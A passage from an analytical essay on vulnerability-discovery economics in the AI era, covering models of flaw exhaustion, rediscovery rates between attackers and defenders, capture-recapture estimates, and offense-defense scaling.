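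More code therefore means a larger backlog unless the search improves. If AI lets programmers write twice as much code with the same number of flaws per line, k doubles, and so does k/ε. AI-written code may have more or fewer flaws per line. Lbath and colleagues cite a benchmark on which a language model introduced new vulnerabilities when writing patches without human review, but that is weak evidence about ordinary development. Premise 5, that new flaws do not outpace repairs, could fail because of the volume of code alone.

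Any fixed method also has theoretical limits. Majumdar and Chavan discuss a proof by Vassilev that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every attack on an AI system. They avoid the conflict by letting the defence change after each round, so that every version misses some attacks but any given attack meets a version that stops it. In ordinary software, the best-known limit is the halting problem: no single program can decide, for every other program, whether it will ever stop running. This doesn't prevent a defender from checking one particular program completely, but it does mean that no general method can do so for every program. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) considers how this limit affects the cost of finding vulnerabilities.

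### More computing or a better model

The most important condition is that every flaw has at least a chance ε of being found. Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, two programmers publicly disagreed about a very similar condition.

Drew Breunig, in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, argued that defenders must now spend more on finding exploits than attackers will spend on using them, provided that models keep improving with larger token budgets. His evidence was AISI's finding that they did so up to the largest budget tested. He compared security to the proof-of-work system behind some cryptocurrencies, in which computers compete by guessing and whoever makes the most guesses tends to win. He expected companies to add a "hardening" stage after writing and reviewing code, in which a model would search for exploits until the money ran out. He also thought that sharing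 the cost would favour widely used open-source libraries, although attackers would have more reason to spend on them too.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and writes as antirez, replied that this is the wrong analogy. Someone who keeps guessing in a proof-of-work contest will eventually succeed, but a model that keeps reading the same code may not. Its runs follow different lines of thought at first, because it samples its output at random, but after enough runs it has tried every line of thought open to it. From then on, its intelligence limits what it can find. In the theorem's terms, ε is zero for a flaw that the model cannot understand, so (1 − 0)^t is still 1 after any number of rounds.

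His example was a flaw that Mythos had found in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security. The flaw is in the handling of selective acknowledgements (SACK), messages in which a computer receiving data reports which stretches have arrived, so that the sender can resend only what is missing. Exploiting it takes three things together:

- The code fails to check the start of the reported stretch properly. Normally this is harmless, because another check requires the start to come before the end.
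- The numbers that mark positions in the data have a fixed size, so a very large difference between two of them overflows and makes the comparison give the wrong answer. Positions then behave like hours on a clock face, where nine can count as either before or after three.
- With a suitable false start, the program enters a branch that its authors thought it could never enter in that state. There it uses a pointer that points to nothing, which will typically crash the system.

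None of these is a serious problem alone. Sanfilippo reports testing the flaw on a weak model, and suggests that readers try OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. He found that weak models sometimes flag the missing check or the overflow, because such code resembles code with known bugs, but do not identify how the pieces combine. Somewhat stronger models produce fewer unfounded reports, so they are less likely to report any problem at all.

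A developer could have acted on the weak model's complaint and added the missing check, which would have broken the chain even if nobody understood why it mattered. The theorem requires only the repair, so ε is above zero for a defender willing to fix everything that looks suspicious. But that defender would also have to act on many warnings about harmless code, and every unnecessary change could introduce a new flaw.

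A larger test supports parts of both positions. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten smaller, cheaper models could find 95 real flaws that the security company AISLE had already found with its own AI tools. Each model scanned the code four times, with and without a short briefing on what the software does. A find counted only if the model's report matched the known flaw's path through the code, its cause, the attacker's way in and the resulting harm, which should have excluded most of the lucky guesses that Sanfilippo describes.

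A single scan found on average 68 percent of the flaws that four scans found, and the three extra scans added 12 to 20 flaws per model. A cheap model can find many real flaws. GPT-OSS 120B found 52 of the 95 in four scans with the briefing, compared with 65 for the best model.

But repeating the scan helped much less than it would have if all the flaws had been equally hard to find. Suppose a model finds about 44 flaws in one scan, which is 68 percent of the best model's total of 65. If every flaw had the same chance of being found each time, four independent scans would find about 87. The best model's lower total suggests that it finds some flaws almost every time and others almost never. Ten flaws went unfound in every scan by all ten models, under both conditions.

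The benchmark probably makes the models look better than they would in an open search. The researchers all worked for or with AISLE, an AI judged the reports, and the models received the files that contained the flaws. AISLE had also originally found every flaw with AI, so the benchmark includes none that were beyond all AI systems. Of the eleven flaws that all ten models missed with the briefing, nine were in C, the language of much basic infrastructure.

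Scanning with several models was more cost-effective than repeating scans with the strongest one. Twelve scans divided among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four scans with the best single model found 65 for $128. This fits the theorem, which requires each flaw to be visible to at least one method that the defender keeps using. It also suggests that Breunig and Sanfilippo are each right for part of the range of spending. More computing helps until a model has found nearly every flaw it can detect, after which only a different or better model helps. A defender with a large budget but an older model may well miss a flaw that an attacker with less money finds using a newer one.

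### Whether the supply runs down

If searching worked as the theorem describes, old code should become harder to attack over time, as people find its flaws and nobody adds new ones. Researchers tried to measure this long before language models existed, with mixed results.

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), used a public database to study four systems: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. If flaws run out, the rate of discovery should follow a falling curve such as

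rate = N b e^(−bt)

where N is the number of flaws at release and b measures how quickly people find them. Rescorla found no significant downward trend in any of the four. For Windows, the numbers were so irregular that the curve could not be fitted at all. When he grouped flaws by the year in which they first appeared in software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, in which case all the work of finding flaws would have done little to improve the software. However, failing to detect a decline isn't the same as showing that there was none. FreeBSD had only 39 flaws in the data, and Rescorla often had to guess a flaw's age from the earliest version that someone had listed as affected.

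Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), had better data. They went through the complete history of OpenBSD's code to work out when each flaw reported over seven and a half years had entered it. Of 140 flaws, 87 were already in the version with which the study began. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Only one of seven statistical models fitted acceptably, and it implied that people had found 67.6 percent of the original flaws, which would leave about 42. Progress was slow, however, as it took at least 2.6 years for people to find half of the original flaws, and later versions had introduced the other 53 flaws in the study. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser.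 Both became less vulnerable with age, but newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

A fall in reports could also mean that fewer people were looking. Ozment and Schechter could not measure how many people had searched OpenBSD, for how long or with what skill. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people submitting security fixes to the Mozilla project changed in proportion to the number of fixes, which makes it difficult to separate how many flaws were left from how much effort went into finding them.

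The search effort increased enormously in 2026. Lbath and colleagues counted CVE records, the public entries that identify each disclosed vulnerability by number. They found 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. From July to October, people reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025, and old flaws made up a somewhat larger share of the total than before. If older code had been running out of serious flaws, the increase should have come mainly from newer code. Lbath and colleagues see "no sign of exhaustion so far", but their evidence on age is patchy because they could date most flaws in the Linux kernel but only 2 to 3 percent of the rest.

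These results are easier to reconcile if each kind of search has its own supply of flaws it can find. The people and tools of 2005 may have been running out of old OpenBSD flaws they could find, while many others, perhaps including the SACK flaw, were beyond them. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that every improvement in AI brings previously undiscoverable flaws within reach and exposes a new set behind them. AISLE sells searches, so it has an interest in the supply never running out. But the company accepts that the total is finite, and its account fits what happened to FFmpeg and OpenBSD. If it is right, reports should fall once current models have gone through the existing code, then rise again when better models arrive. Reports were still rising in October 2026, so it's too early to tell whether the predicted fall will happen.

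### Estimating how many flaws remain

A defender who has searched for a while would like to know how many flaws are left. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and one of their methods, capture-recapture, works for flaws too. Run two independent searches. If the first finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m appear in both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The estimate assumes that the second search finds the same share of the first search's flaws as it does of all flaws. If the first search finds 40 flaws and the second finds 30, with 24 in common, then the second search found 60 percent of the first one's flaws. Its 30 flaws should therefore be about 60 percent of the total, which makes the total about 50. Together the searches found 46 different flaws, so about four remain.

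Now suppose the program really has 100 flaws and neither search can detect 50 of them. Of the other 50, the first search finds 80 percent and the second 60 percent. The expected results are again 40, 30 and 24, and the estimate is again 50. The defender thinks four flaws remain when the true number is 54. The defender could not discover this mistake from the data, because the 50 undetectable flaws do not affect the results of either search.

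Less extreme versions of this problem are common. If both searches tend to find the same easy flaws, they overlap too much and the estimate is too low. Simecek and colleagues found this kind of correlation between repeated scans by the same model, so such scans are poorly suited to capture-recapture. Pairing a model with a human expert or a fuzzer would probably be better, though even these pairs may miss the same kinds of flaws.

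Another approach comes from the study of species, where many species seen only once suggest that more remain unseen. The Good–Turing estimate puts the chance that the next sighting is a new species at roughly the number of species seen exactly once divided by the total number of sightings. Suppose repeated scans have produced 200 valid reports of 60 different flaws, 12 of which appeared only once. The chance that the next valid report describes a new flaw is about 12/200, or 6 percent. If another eight flaws appeared exactly twice, a related formula, the Chao estimator, estimates that at least 12²/(2 × 8) = 9 flaws remain unseen. These methods don't require every flaw to be equally easy to find, but they, too, estimate only what the same kind of search would find if it continued.

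Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, used the idea of species to work out how many more machines it takes to keep finding flaws. They ran two popular fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs, using over four years of processor time. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer found the same flaws in half the time. But finding new flaws at a steady pace required exponentially more machines. In one of their examples, finding each additional flaw in a day's search might take twice as many machines as the last.

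Under the coverage theorem, the number of rounds needed to find a flaw is proportional to 1/ε. Suppose a program has a few flaws with ε = 0.1, a few with 0.01, a few with 0.001 and so on. The defender finds the easy flaws almost at once, but each new group takes ten times as long as the one before.

Böhme and Falk show that this can favour whoever searches first. Suppose Google's fuzzers, running on 25,000 machines, have stopped finding flaws. Google then runs them on 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five more critical flaws and fixes them. An attacker who then runs the same fuzzers for a month on five million machines, twice as many as Google, has at most about a 15 percent chance of finding even one new critical flaw. The attacker would need at least 250 million machines to find five. Breunig's rule is therefore too pessimistic for this kind of contest, because an attacker can outspend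 the defender and still probably find no new critical flaws.

The example depends on the attacker using the same fuzzers as Google. The same relationship between machines and flaws found wouldn't hold for an attacker with a better method. A language model, for instance, might find in one afternoon a flaw that Google's fuzzers would need a million machines to find. Böhme and Falk also assumed that extra machines work together with no loss of efficiency, and simulated them by rescaling the times from ordinary runs. Real losses would only increase the number of machines needed to find new flaws.

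### What an empty search shows

Suppose a defender runs a model on a program 300 times and the model finds no flaws. If the program had a flaw that the model detects in 1 percent of runs, the chance of missing it in all 300 runs would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. A defender who initially thought such a flaw was 50 percent likely should now lower that estimate to about 5 percent.

If a flaw is beyond the model's abilities, the 300 runs would find nothing whether or not it was there. A defender who began with a 50 percent estimate that the flaw existed should therefore still be at 50 percent, and another 300 runs would not change that. An attacker with a better model might find the flaw on the first attempt, and the defender's empty search gives almost no information about how likely this is. The search is good evidence that attackers with the same model or a weaker one would also find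 nothing, as long as they have no better way of using it.

If Sanfilippo is right about the SACK flaw, a weak model raises vague alarms about the code, a stronger one dismisses them, and only a much stronger one finds the real problem. A defender who upgraded to a somewhat better model and saw the alarms disappear might wrongly conclude that the code was safe.

Defenders should also be cautious about short reports. *Beyond Single Bugs (2025)* tested models on files with different numbers of known flaws and found that they tended to stop early. Qwen2.5-72B found 91 percent of the flaws in C files that had only one, but 39 percent in files that had nine. That model is old, and newer ones may stop early less often. Even so, the defender's best response is to fix the reported flaws and search the same file again, which takes little effort.

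Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, recommend that anyone publishing AI-discovered flaws also state the number of runs and the cost of the failed ones. Readers need the same figures to judge a search that found nothing. If each run has a 1 percent chance of finding a particular flaw, three runs will miss it 97 percent of the time, while three hundred will miss it about 5 percent of the time.

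## Whether defenders find the same flaws as attackers

Whether premise 3 holds depends less on how many flaws the defender finds than on whether they include the ones the attacker knows about. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and an attacker knows of one. A defender who has fixed 900 of the others is still exposed to that attacker, even though fixing that one flaw would have been enough.

### Anderson's calculation

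The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), imagined two people searching Windows 2000 for bugs. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to steal a list of informers from a British Army computer. Brian's job is to find the bugs first. The software has a million bugs, and each would take an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, so he can test for 10 million hours a year. After one year, Paddy has found one bug and Brian has found 100,000, but there is only a 10 percent chance that Brian has found Paddy's.

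These results don't follow from the stated hours. At the stated rates, Brian would find about 10,000 bugs in 10 million hours and have a 1 percent chance of having found Paddy's. He would need about 100 million hours to get the results Anderson reports. The error doesn't weaken the argument, since Brian's chance of finding Paddy's bug in the stated hours is even lower than Anderson says.

With 100 million hours, the calculation goes as follows. If a flaw takes m hours to find on average, and discoveries come at random, the chance of finding it within h hours is

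1 − e^(−h/m)

For Paddy, h/m is one in a million, so with a million flaws to look for he finds about one. For Brian, h/m is 0.1, which gives him a 9.5 percent chance of finding any particular flaw, including Paddy's, and he finds about 95,000 in total. Brian has worked 100,000 times as long as Paddy and will still probably miss Paddy's flaw. To have a 95 percent chance of finding it, he would need about 3 billion hours, three million times as many as Paddy worked.

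More time doesn't help Brian at first. Anderson writes that Brian will have found Paddy's first bug after ten years, though the chance is really 63 percent, and by then Paddy will have found about nine more. On average, Brian will have missed 3.7 of Paddy's ten bugs, up from 0.9 of one after the first year. The number he has missed starts to fall only after the tenth year, and it is still about 1.5 after thirty years, when Windows 2000 is no longer in use.

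Anderson considered several things that might reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1 percent of the bugs mattered for security, Paddy would need 100 volunteers to find one in a year, but Brian's chance of having found the same one would not change. A single repair might remove many flaws, as when a new compiler (the program that turns source code into a working program) eliminates a whole type of memory error. Designers could also make the security-critical part of a system small enough to search completely. Anderson doubted that software companies would do this, because other developers would then find it harder to write programs for their platforms.

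The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that every flaw is equally hard to find. Suppose that a program has 1,000 flaws, and that an attacker and a defender each find 100. If the flaws are equally hard, about 10 of the attacker's 100 will also be among the defender's. Now suppose that 100 of the flaws are easy, so that each side has an 82 percent chance of finding any one of them, and that the other 900 are hard, with a 2 percent chance. Each side still finds 100 on average, but about 68 are the same. In general, if each side has a chance pᵢ of finding flaw i, the defender will have found this share of the attacker's flaws:

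overlap = Σpᵢ² / Σpᵢ

The more the flaws vary in how hard they are to find, the more often defenders and attackers find the same ones. Brian's disadvantage therefore depends on the size of this overlap, which can't be worked out by arithmetic alone and which several researchers have tried to measure.

### How often people find the same flaw

Rediscovery means independently finding a flaw that someone else has already found. The study closest to Paddy and Brian's situation is *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, from a private group code-named BUSBY that finds flaws and builds exploits for them. They checked which of the underlying flaws other people had since found and made public.

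About 40 percent of the flaws became public over the full fourteen years, but the share was only 5.76 percent in a typical year and 0.87 percent in a typical 90 days. Ablon and Bogart estimate that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before someone discloses its flaw, and that a quarter last more than nine and a half years.

The lifetime and the annual rate are not very consistent. Ablon and Bogart calculated the lifetime with a model that assumes a constant risk of disclosure. Under that model, a life of 6.9 years means that about 13.5 percent of flaws become public each year, more than twice the annual rate of 5.76 percent. Part of the difference probably comes from the flaws whose status they could not determine, which they left out of the lifetime estimate but kept in the annual rate. The annual rate is also a median of figures that varied a great deal from year to year. A fair reading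 of the RAND data is that between 5 and 14 percent of flaws become public each year.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used defenders' records instead. They looked at reports of serious flaws in four products and counted how many flaws two parties had reported before a fix became public. They found 340 among 2,679 flaws, or 12.7 percent. The rate was 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser, 14.0 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for the Android phone system. It was only 3.5 percent for OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, but that figure rests on two duplicates among 57 flaws. It also leaves out the best-known case, OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw, which two groups found within days of each other in 2014 after it had sat in the code for years. The project's records list only one of them as the finder.

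An earlier version of the paper put the rate higher, at 15 to 20 percent within a year, according to Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*. The blog post *Something is very wrong with Belfer bug* (2017) objected that two bug records merged by Chrome's developers don't show that two people found the bug independently. *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) acknowledged two mistakes within weeks. Many of the duplicates came from Google's own automatic testing system or from one person reporting twice. After the team checked the Chrome records by hand and kept only the flaws in stable releases, the rate for Chrome fell from 13.8 to 10.8 percent.

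The revised figures could still be too low or too high. The count for each flaw leaves out discoveries made after the fix comes out, because nobody gains much by reporting a flaw that everyone knows about. Some of the counted discoveries were probably not independent, since researchers often follow each other to a part of a program where someone has just found a flaw. The rate of duplicate reports also varies with severity. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, told Herr and colleagues that its customers received duplicate reports for 16.9 percent of the most severe flaws and 28.1 percent of those one level down.

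Herr and colleagues reject RAND's finding that fewer than 1 percent of flaws are rediscovered within 90 days, noting that RAND's dataset is small and secret. In their own data, the three-month figures were 9.5 percent for Chrome and 20.2 percent for Android. But the two studies also measure different things. People who report to the same bounty programme tend to look for similar flaws with similar tools, often at the same time. RAND's data came from BUSBY, whose researchers were building exploits in private, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that such people look for different flaws with different techniques. RAND's low rate is therefore probably the better guide to how often defenders find the flaws that skilled attackers hold.

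The third set of estimates comes from a simulation of the market in unknown flaws by Katie Moussouris, then at HackerOne, and researchers from MIT, Harvard and Facebook. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports that the flaws found by attackers and defenders overlapped by 9 percent in young software and 0.8 percent in mature software. (Ablon and Bogart give the second figure as 0.08 percent, which is probably a copying error.) Herr and colleagues noted in 2017 that no formal paper had described the simulation's method or data. Still, a lower overlap in mature software is plausible, because people have already removed most of the easy flaws that everyone finds. The remaining flaws are closer to Anderson's case, where every flaw is hard to find.

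In HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, Moussouris concluded that defenders should try to find the particular flaws that attackers already hold, which she calls "bug collisions", and that better search tools would achieve this more efficiently than more experts. Ordinary searching is still useful when overlap is low. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used rediscovery in Chromium and Firefox to measure how hard flaws are to find, and concluded that finding and patching them makes it harder for attackers to find any, so an attacker who would once have needed a week may now need months.

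However, these rates offer little protection against an attacker who already has flaws to use. If the overlap is 13 percent and the attacker has one flaw, there is an 87 percent chance that the defender has missed it. To stop an attacker with five flaws, the defender must have found all five. Assuming the five are independent, a 95 percent chance of that requires about a 99 percent chance of having found each one, which is far above any measured rate.

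### Duplicate findings by AI systems

All of these studies concern people, sometimes helped by fuzzers, but in 2026 the maintainers of the Linux kernel began to see a different pattern. Willy Tarreau, a developer who helps handle the kernel's security reports, says that its security list received two or three reports a week two years earlier and five to ten a day in early 2026, when most were correct (quoted in Willison 2026). The maintainers were also seeing duplicates every day, from people using the same or slightly different tools, which Tarreau says "never happened before".

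By May the duplicates had become a serious burden. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026) quotes Torvalds, who created Linux, complaining of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools". New kernel documentation states that several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*, the documentation now requires people to report AI-found bugs publicly. Keeping a bug secret presumably helps little when several people have found it independently, because an attacker may well have found it too.

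Tarreau and Torvalds were describing their workload, and more reports would produce more duplicates even if the overlap between any two searchers had stayed the same. If each searcher independently has a 1 percent chance of finding a given flaw, the chance that at least two of them find it is 0.4 percent with ten searchers and 26 percent with 100. The same-day timing is harder to explain by volume alone and suggests that the tools are leading people to the same flaws.

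In other cases from 2026, separate searchers also found the same flaw. A separate team reported the WordPress database flaw that Kues had found. Searchlight Cyber found a cPanel flaw while attackers were using it, which is the sort of collision Moussouris wanted. But a single success like that doesn't show how many flaws attackers hold that the same search would have missed.

The benchmark by Simecek and colleagues gives a rough figure. When the models had a short briefing, GPT-OSS 120B found 52 of the 95 flaws and the best model found 65. All ten models missed the same eleven, so the finds of these two came from at most 84 flaws. They must therefore have shared at least

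65 + 52 − 84 = 33

That is at least 63 percent of what GPT-OSS found, several times the overlap rates for human searchers. The overlap would probably be smaller in an open search of a large program, where two models might well search different parts of it.

The misses overlapped too, and all ten models missed the same eleven of the 95 flaws. If their misses had been independent, all ten would have shared fewer than two misses on average, even if each model had found only a third of the flaws. The best models found far more than a third.

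### The same model on both sides

A defender who uses the same model as an attacker will tend to find and miss the same flaws. The missed flaws do no harm until someone searches with a different method.

*The Symmetry Problem* (van der Baan, 2026), written for the security firm NCC Group, argues that attackers' and defenders' tools learned from the same public records of past flaws, so both are good at finding the kinds of flaw that people have documented and bad at finding the rest. One of its examples is a site that lets a customer see someone else's records by changing a number in a request. The request is valid, but the site never checks who owns the record. A tool can recognise this flaw only if it has information about who is allowed to see which records. A person who understands the business can recognise it, so van der Baan expects human attackers to find flaws that AI systems on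 both sides miss.

As evidence, van der Baan cites a benchmark on which AI tools succeeded in about 87 percent of tests built from published flaws but only about 13 percent under realistic conditions. He also notes that the flaws Google's Big Sleep system found in 2024 were all memory errors. NCC Group sells security testing by human experts, and most of this evidence was already old when he published it in June 2026. A month later, Kues's model found the logic bug in WordPress, so the particular blind spot van der Baan describes has shrunk. But ten models from different companies all missed the same eleven flaws, which suggests that he is still right about the general problem.

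With this kind of flaw, defenders also have an advantage that van der Baan doesn't discuss. The owner of a billing system knows its rules for discounts and permissions, which an outsider has to guess, and can write them down for the model to check the system against.

An attacker could find more usable flaws by using a different method from the defender's. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and model X can find 60 of them. The defender uses X to find and close 54. An attacker who also uses X and finds 20 of those 60 can expect two to still be open. A second attacker uses model Y, which can also find 60 flaws, 45 of which X can find too. Of the 20 flaws this attacker finds, about 15 are ones X can find, and 1.5 of those are still open. The other five are all open because X can't find them. The second attacker can therefore expect 6.5 usable flaws, more than three times as many as the first,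 even though Y can find no more flaws than X.

If the defender keeps running X until it has found all 60 flaws, the second attacker still has five. If the defender runs Y instead and closes 90 percent of the flaws Y can find, the attacker's expected number of flaws falls to about 0.65, assuming the two models' remaining misses are independent. The second searcher could also be a fuzzer or a person.

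An attacker who expects a defender to rely on a popular model can run the same model on open-source code, assume that the defender has already fixed the flaws it reports, and look for others. Reliance on one model also makes bug bounties less varied, because hunters who all run the same model will mostly report the same flaws.

Overlap also makes it more important for defenders to act first. If a defender and an attacker use the same tool and find the same flaw on the same day, the defender's discovery is useful only if the flaw is repaired before the attack.

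### When searching harder helps the attacker

So far the amount of searching has mostly been fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask what happens when both sides increase their effort together, as they might if everyone got a better search system at once. They use a contest success function, a formula that gives the attacker's expected success from the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D:

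E[S] = F(A, D)

A wall along a border illustrates Garfinkel and Dafoe's basic idea. Half a wall is nearly useless because the attacker walks around it, so a complete wall is worth far more than twice as much. At low levels of investment, extra resources mostly help the attacker, who can use them wherever the defender has left a gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "gap exploitation." At high levels, the defender leaves few gaps, which they call "defensive saturation."

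For software, suppose that a program has N flaws, and measure effort so that one unit finds one flaw on average. The attacker's success is the number of flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not. The formula takes three steps:

1. The attacker finds A flaws.
2. The defender finds D of the N flaws, so the chance of having missed any particular one is 1 − D/N.
3. The two searches are independent, so the attacker can expect to hold A(1 − D/N) flaws that the defender has missed.

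This holds until one side has found all N flaws, after which more effort adds nothing. If both sides make the same effort x, the attacker's expected total is x(1 − x/N). For a program with 100 flaws:

| Flaws each side finds | Chance that the defender has missed a given flaw | Attacker's flaws that remain open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 25 | 75% | 18.75 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 75 | 25% | 18.75 |
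| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

The attacker's total rises until each side has found half of the flaws, then falls. Giving the defender twice the attacker's effort halves the peak to 12.5, but the peak still comes when the defender has found 50 flaws. The peak comes at this point for any fixed ratio of effort, as long as the defender makes at least half as much effort as the attacker. In this model, the turning point therefore depends only on the share of all flaws that the defender has found.

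Past the turning point, more searching by both sides reduces the danger, but passing it doesn't make the program safe. When each side has found 90 of the 100 flaws, the attacker is expected to have nine that the defender has missed, as many as when each side had found ten. That number doesn't fall below one until each side has found 99.

For simplicity, Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that no new flaws appear during the search, and that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last until none remain. They report that the basic pattern still holds under reasonable changes to these assumptions.

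The last assumption matters least. If discoveries come at random, as in Anderson's calculation, both sides find new flaws more slowly over time. With equal effort, the attacker's total still peaks when each side has found half of the flaws, but this takes about 69 units of effort for 100 flaws instead of 50. Paddy's stock of open bugs followed the same kind of curve, growing for ten years before it began to shrink. It peaked later, when Brian had found 63 percent of the bugs, because Paddy's effort was so small.

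Defenders benefit when they tend to find the same flaws as attackers, as Garfinkel and Dafoe note. In a simple version with equal effort, the defender is certain to find a share c of the flaws the attacker finds, and discoveries of the rest are independent. The number of flaws that only the attacker finds is then (1 − c)x(1 − x/N). If c is 60 percent, the peak in the example drops from 25 flaws to 10. Using the same models as attackers could therefore protect defenders during the dangerous period before the turning point, provided that attackers don't switch to something else.

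New flaws help the attacker, because a program that gains flaws as fast as the defender removes them never reaches saturation. The model also treats a flaw as useless to the attacker once the defender has found it. If the attacker and defender both find all 100 flaws but the defender fixes only 90 percent of them, the attacker can still use the other 10.

Garfinkel and Dafoe compare the search for software flaws with missile defence to show that saturation isn't guaranteed. Any interceptor may miss, and if a ship fires too many at once, they get in each other's way. If both sides fire more missiles in the same ratio, more of the attacker's get through, and there is probably no level at which this reverses. Software defenders can reach saturation only if the number of flaws is finite and their tools can find nearly all of them.

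Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-term effect of automated tools ambiguous. Finding more flaws would help attackers at first, while greater similarity between tools would help defenders. In the long run, they expect defenders to win clearly if their tools can find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appear.

### Which side of the turning point software is on

If defenders and attackers find flaws independently, the defender has found the same share of the attacker's flaws as of all flaws. The measured rediscovery rate is then also an estimate of the share of all flaws that the defender has found. The figures from before 2018, mostly between 5 and 22 percent, would mean that human defenders had found well under half.

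They had probably found an even smaller share of the flaws than that. When some flaws are easier to find than others, both sides find the easy ones, so the overlap is larger than the share of all flaws that the defender has found. An overlap of 10 percent is therefore good evidence that the defender has found less than half of them. Two AI models with a 63 percent overlap may be finding the same easy flaws, so that figure isn't good evidence that the defender has found more than half. If an attacker deliberately looks where defenders don't, however, a low overlap could make the defender's share look smaller than it is.

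Individual programs can differ a lot. Ozment and Schechter's estimate that people had found 67.6 percent of the original flaws in OpenBSD would put that code past the turning point. But that total includes only flaws that people could find at the time, and a better model that can find more can put both sides back before the turning point. Suppose each side has independently found 90 of 100 flaws, so the attacker holds nine that the defender has missed. A new model then makes another 100 detectable, and each side finds 30 of them. The attacker gains 30 × 0.7 = 21 flaws that the defender has missed, for a total of 30. Each jump in ability can therefore start a new period in which searching helps the attacker, even in code that defenders had nearly finished searching.

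The rise in reports of serious old flaws from July to October 2026 suggests that much widely used software was in this position that year. But the reports don't show how many flaws are left, so we can't tell from them whether defenders have now found more than half of the flaws current models can find.

A more direct test would start with flaws that attackers are known to have used before any defender knew about them. Researchers could restore each program to its state before the attack, run current defensive tools on it without hints, and count how many of the attackers' flaws the tools find. The models would have to be trained before the flaws were disclosed, or they might remember the answers. If the tools found 20 percent, defenders would be about where Herr and colleagues found them in 2017. At 80 percent, they would probably be past the turning point against attackers of that kind.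 Repeating the test with another company's model would show how many of the misses were specific to the first model.

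## Why defending can be harder than attacking with the same tools

Even when an attacker and a defender run the same model and find the same flaws, the defender's task can be harder. The defender has to block every way in, while the attacker needs only one. Attackers can usually see that an attack has worked, but defenders can rarely be certain that they have fixed a flaw. Defenders must also keep the software working when they repair it, which attackers can ignore. Better models don't remove these differences, though they may make some matter less.

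### One open path or none

A defender is in a very poor position if any single flaw is enough to let an attacker in. Suppose there are 1,000 such flaws, each with a 10 percent chance of still being open. The defender can expect 100 of them to be open, and the chance that all are closed is effectively zero. Brian, the defender in Anderson's calculation, had the same problem.

Many attacks, however, are chains of steps, like Kues's attack on WordPress. The attacker needs every step in a chain to be open, so the defender can break that chain by closing one.

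To see how much this helps, suppose there are n separate paths into a system. Each has k steps, and each step is open with probability p. If all the steps are independent, the chance that at least one path is open all the way is

1 − (1 − p^k)^n

For 1,000 three-step paths and p = 10 percent, the calculation goes as follows:

1. A given path is open with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.
2. All 1,000 paths are closed with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent.
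3. The chance that some path is open is therefore about 63 percent.

If the defender reduces p to 5 percent, the chance that at least one path is open falls to about 12 percent. Halving the chance at each step makes a three-step path eight times less likely to be open, so modest improvements across the whole system can help a lot. With one-step attacks, the defender would have to reduce each flaw's chance of being open to 1 in 8,000 to get the same result. But an attacker with a better search can cancel the gain by finding more paths. With 8,000 paths and p = 5 percent, the chance that at least one is open returns to 63 percent.

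Real steps are seldom independent. A neglected server may have an old flaw, a weak password and nobody reading its logs. Suppose each step is still open 10 percent of the time, but when the first step of a path is open, each of the other two is open half the time. A path is then open with probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. The attacker can expect 25 of 1,000 paths to be open, and at least one almost certainly is.

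Correlation between paths can lower the chance that an attacker has any way in. Suppose all 1,000 paths end with the same step, such as getting through one login gateway, and that this step is open 10 percent of the time. About ten paths work when the gateway is open, and none work when it is closed. The chance of a way in is therefore about 10 percent, compared with 63 percent for independent paths, even though the average number of open paths is one in both cases. A defender who can route everything through a few points has much less to check, though a mistake at one of those points is worse.

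### Checking an attack and checking a repair

Kues's model proved that its attack worked by reading the file he had named on the WordPress server. A repair is harder to confirm because it has to hold for every input that an attacker might send. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take 585 years. Failed attacks alone can't show that a repair works unless they cover every input, because a single untested input could still defeat it.

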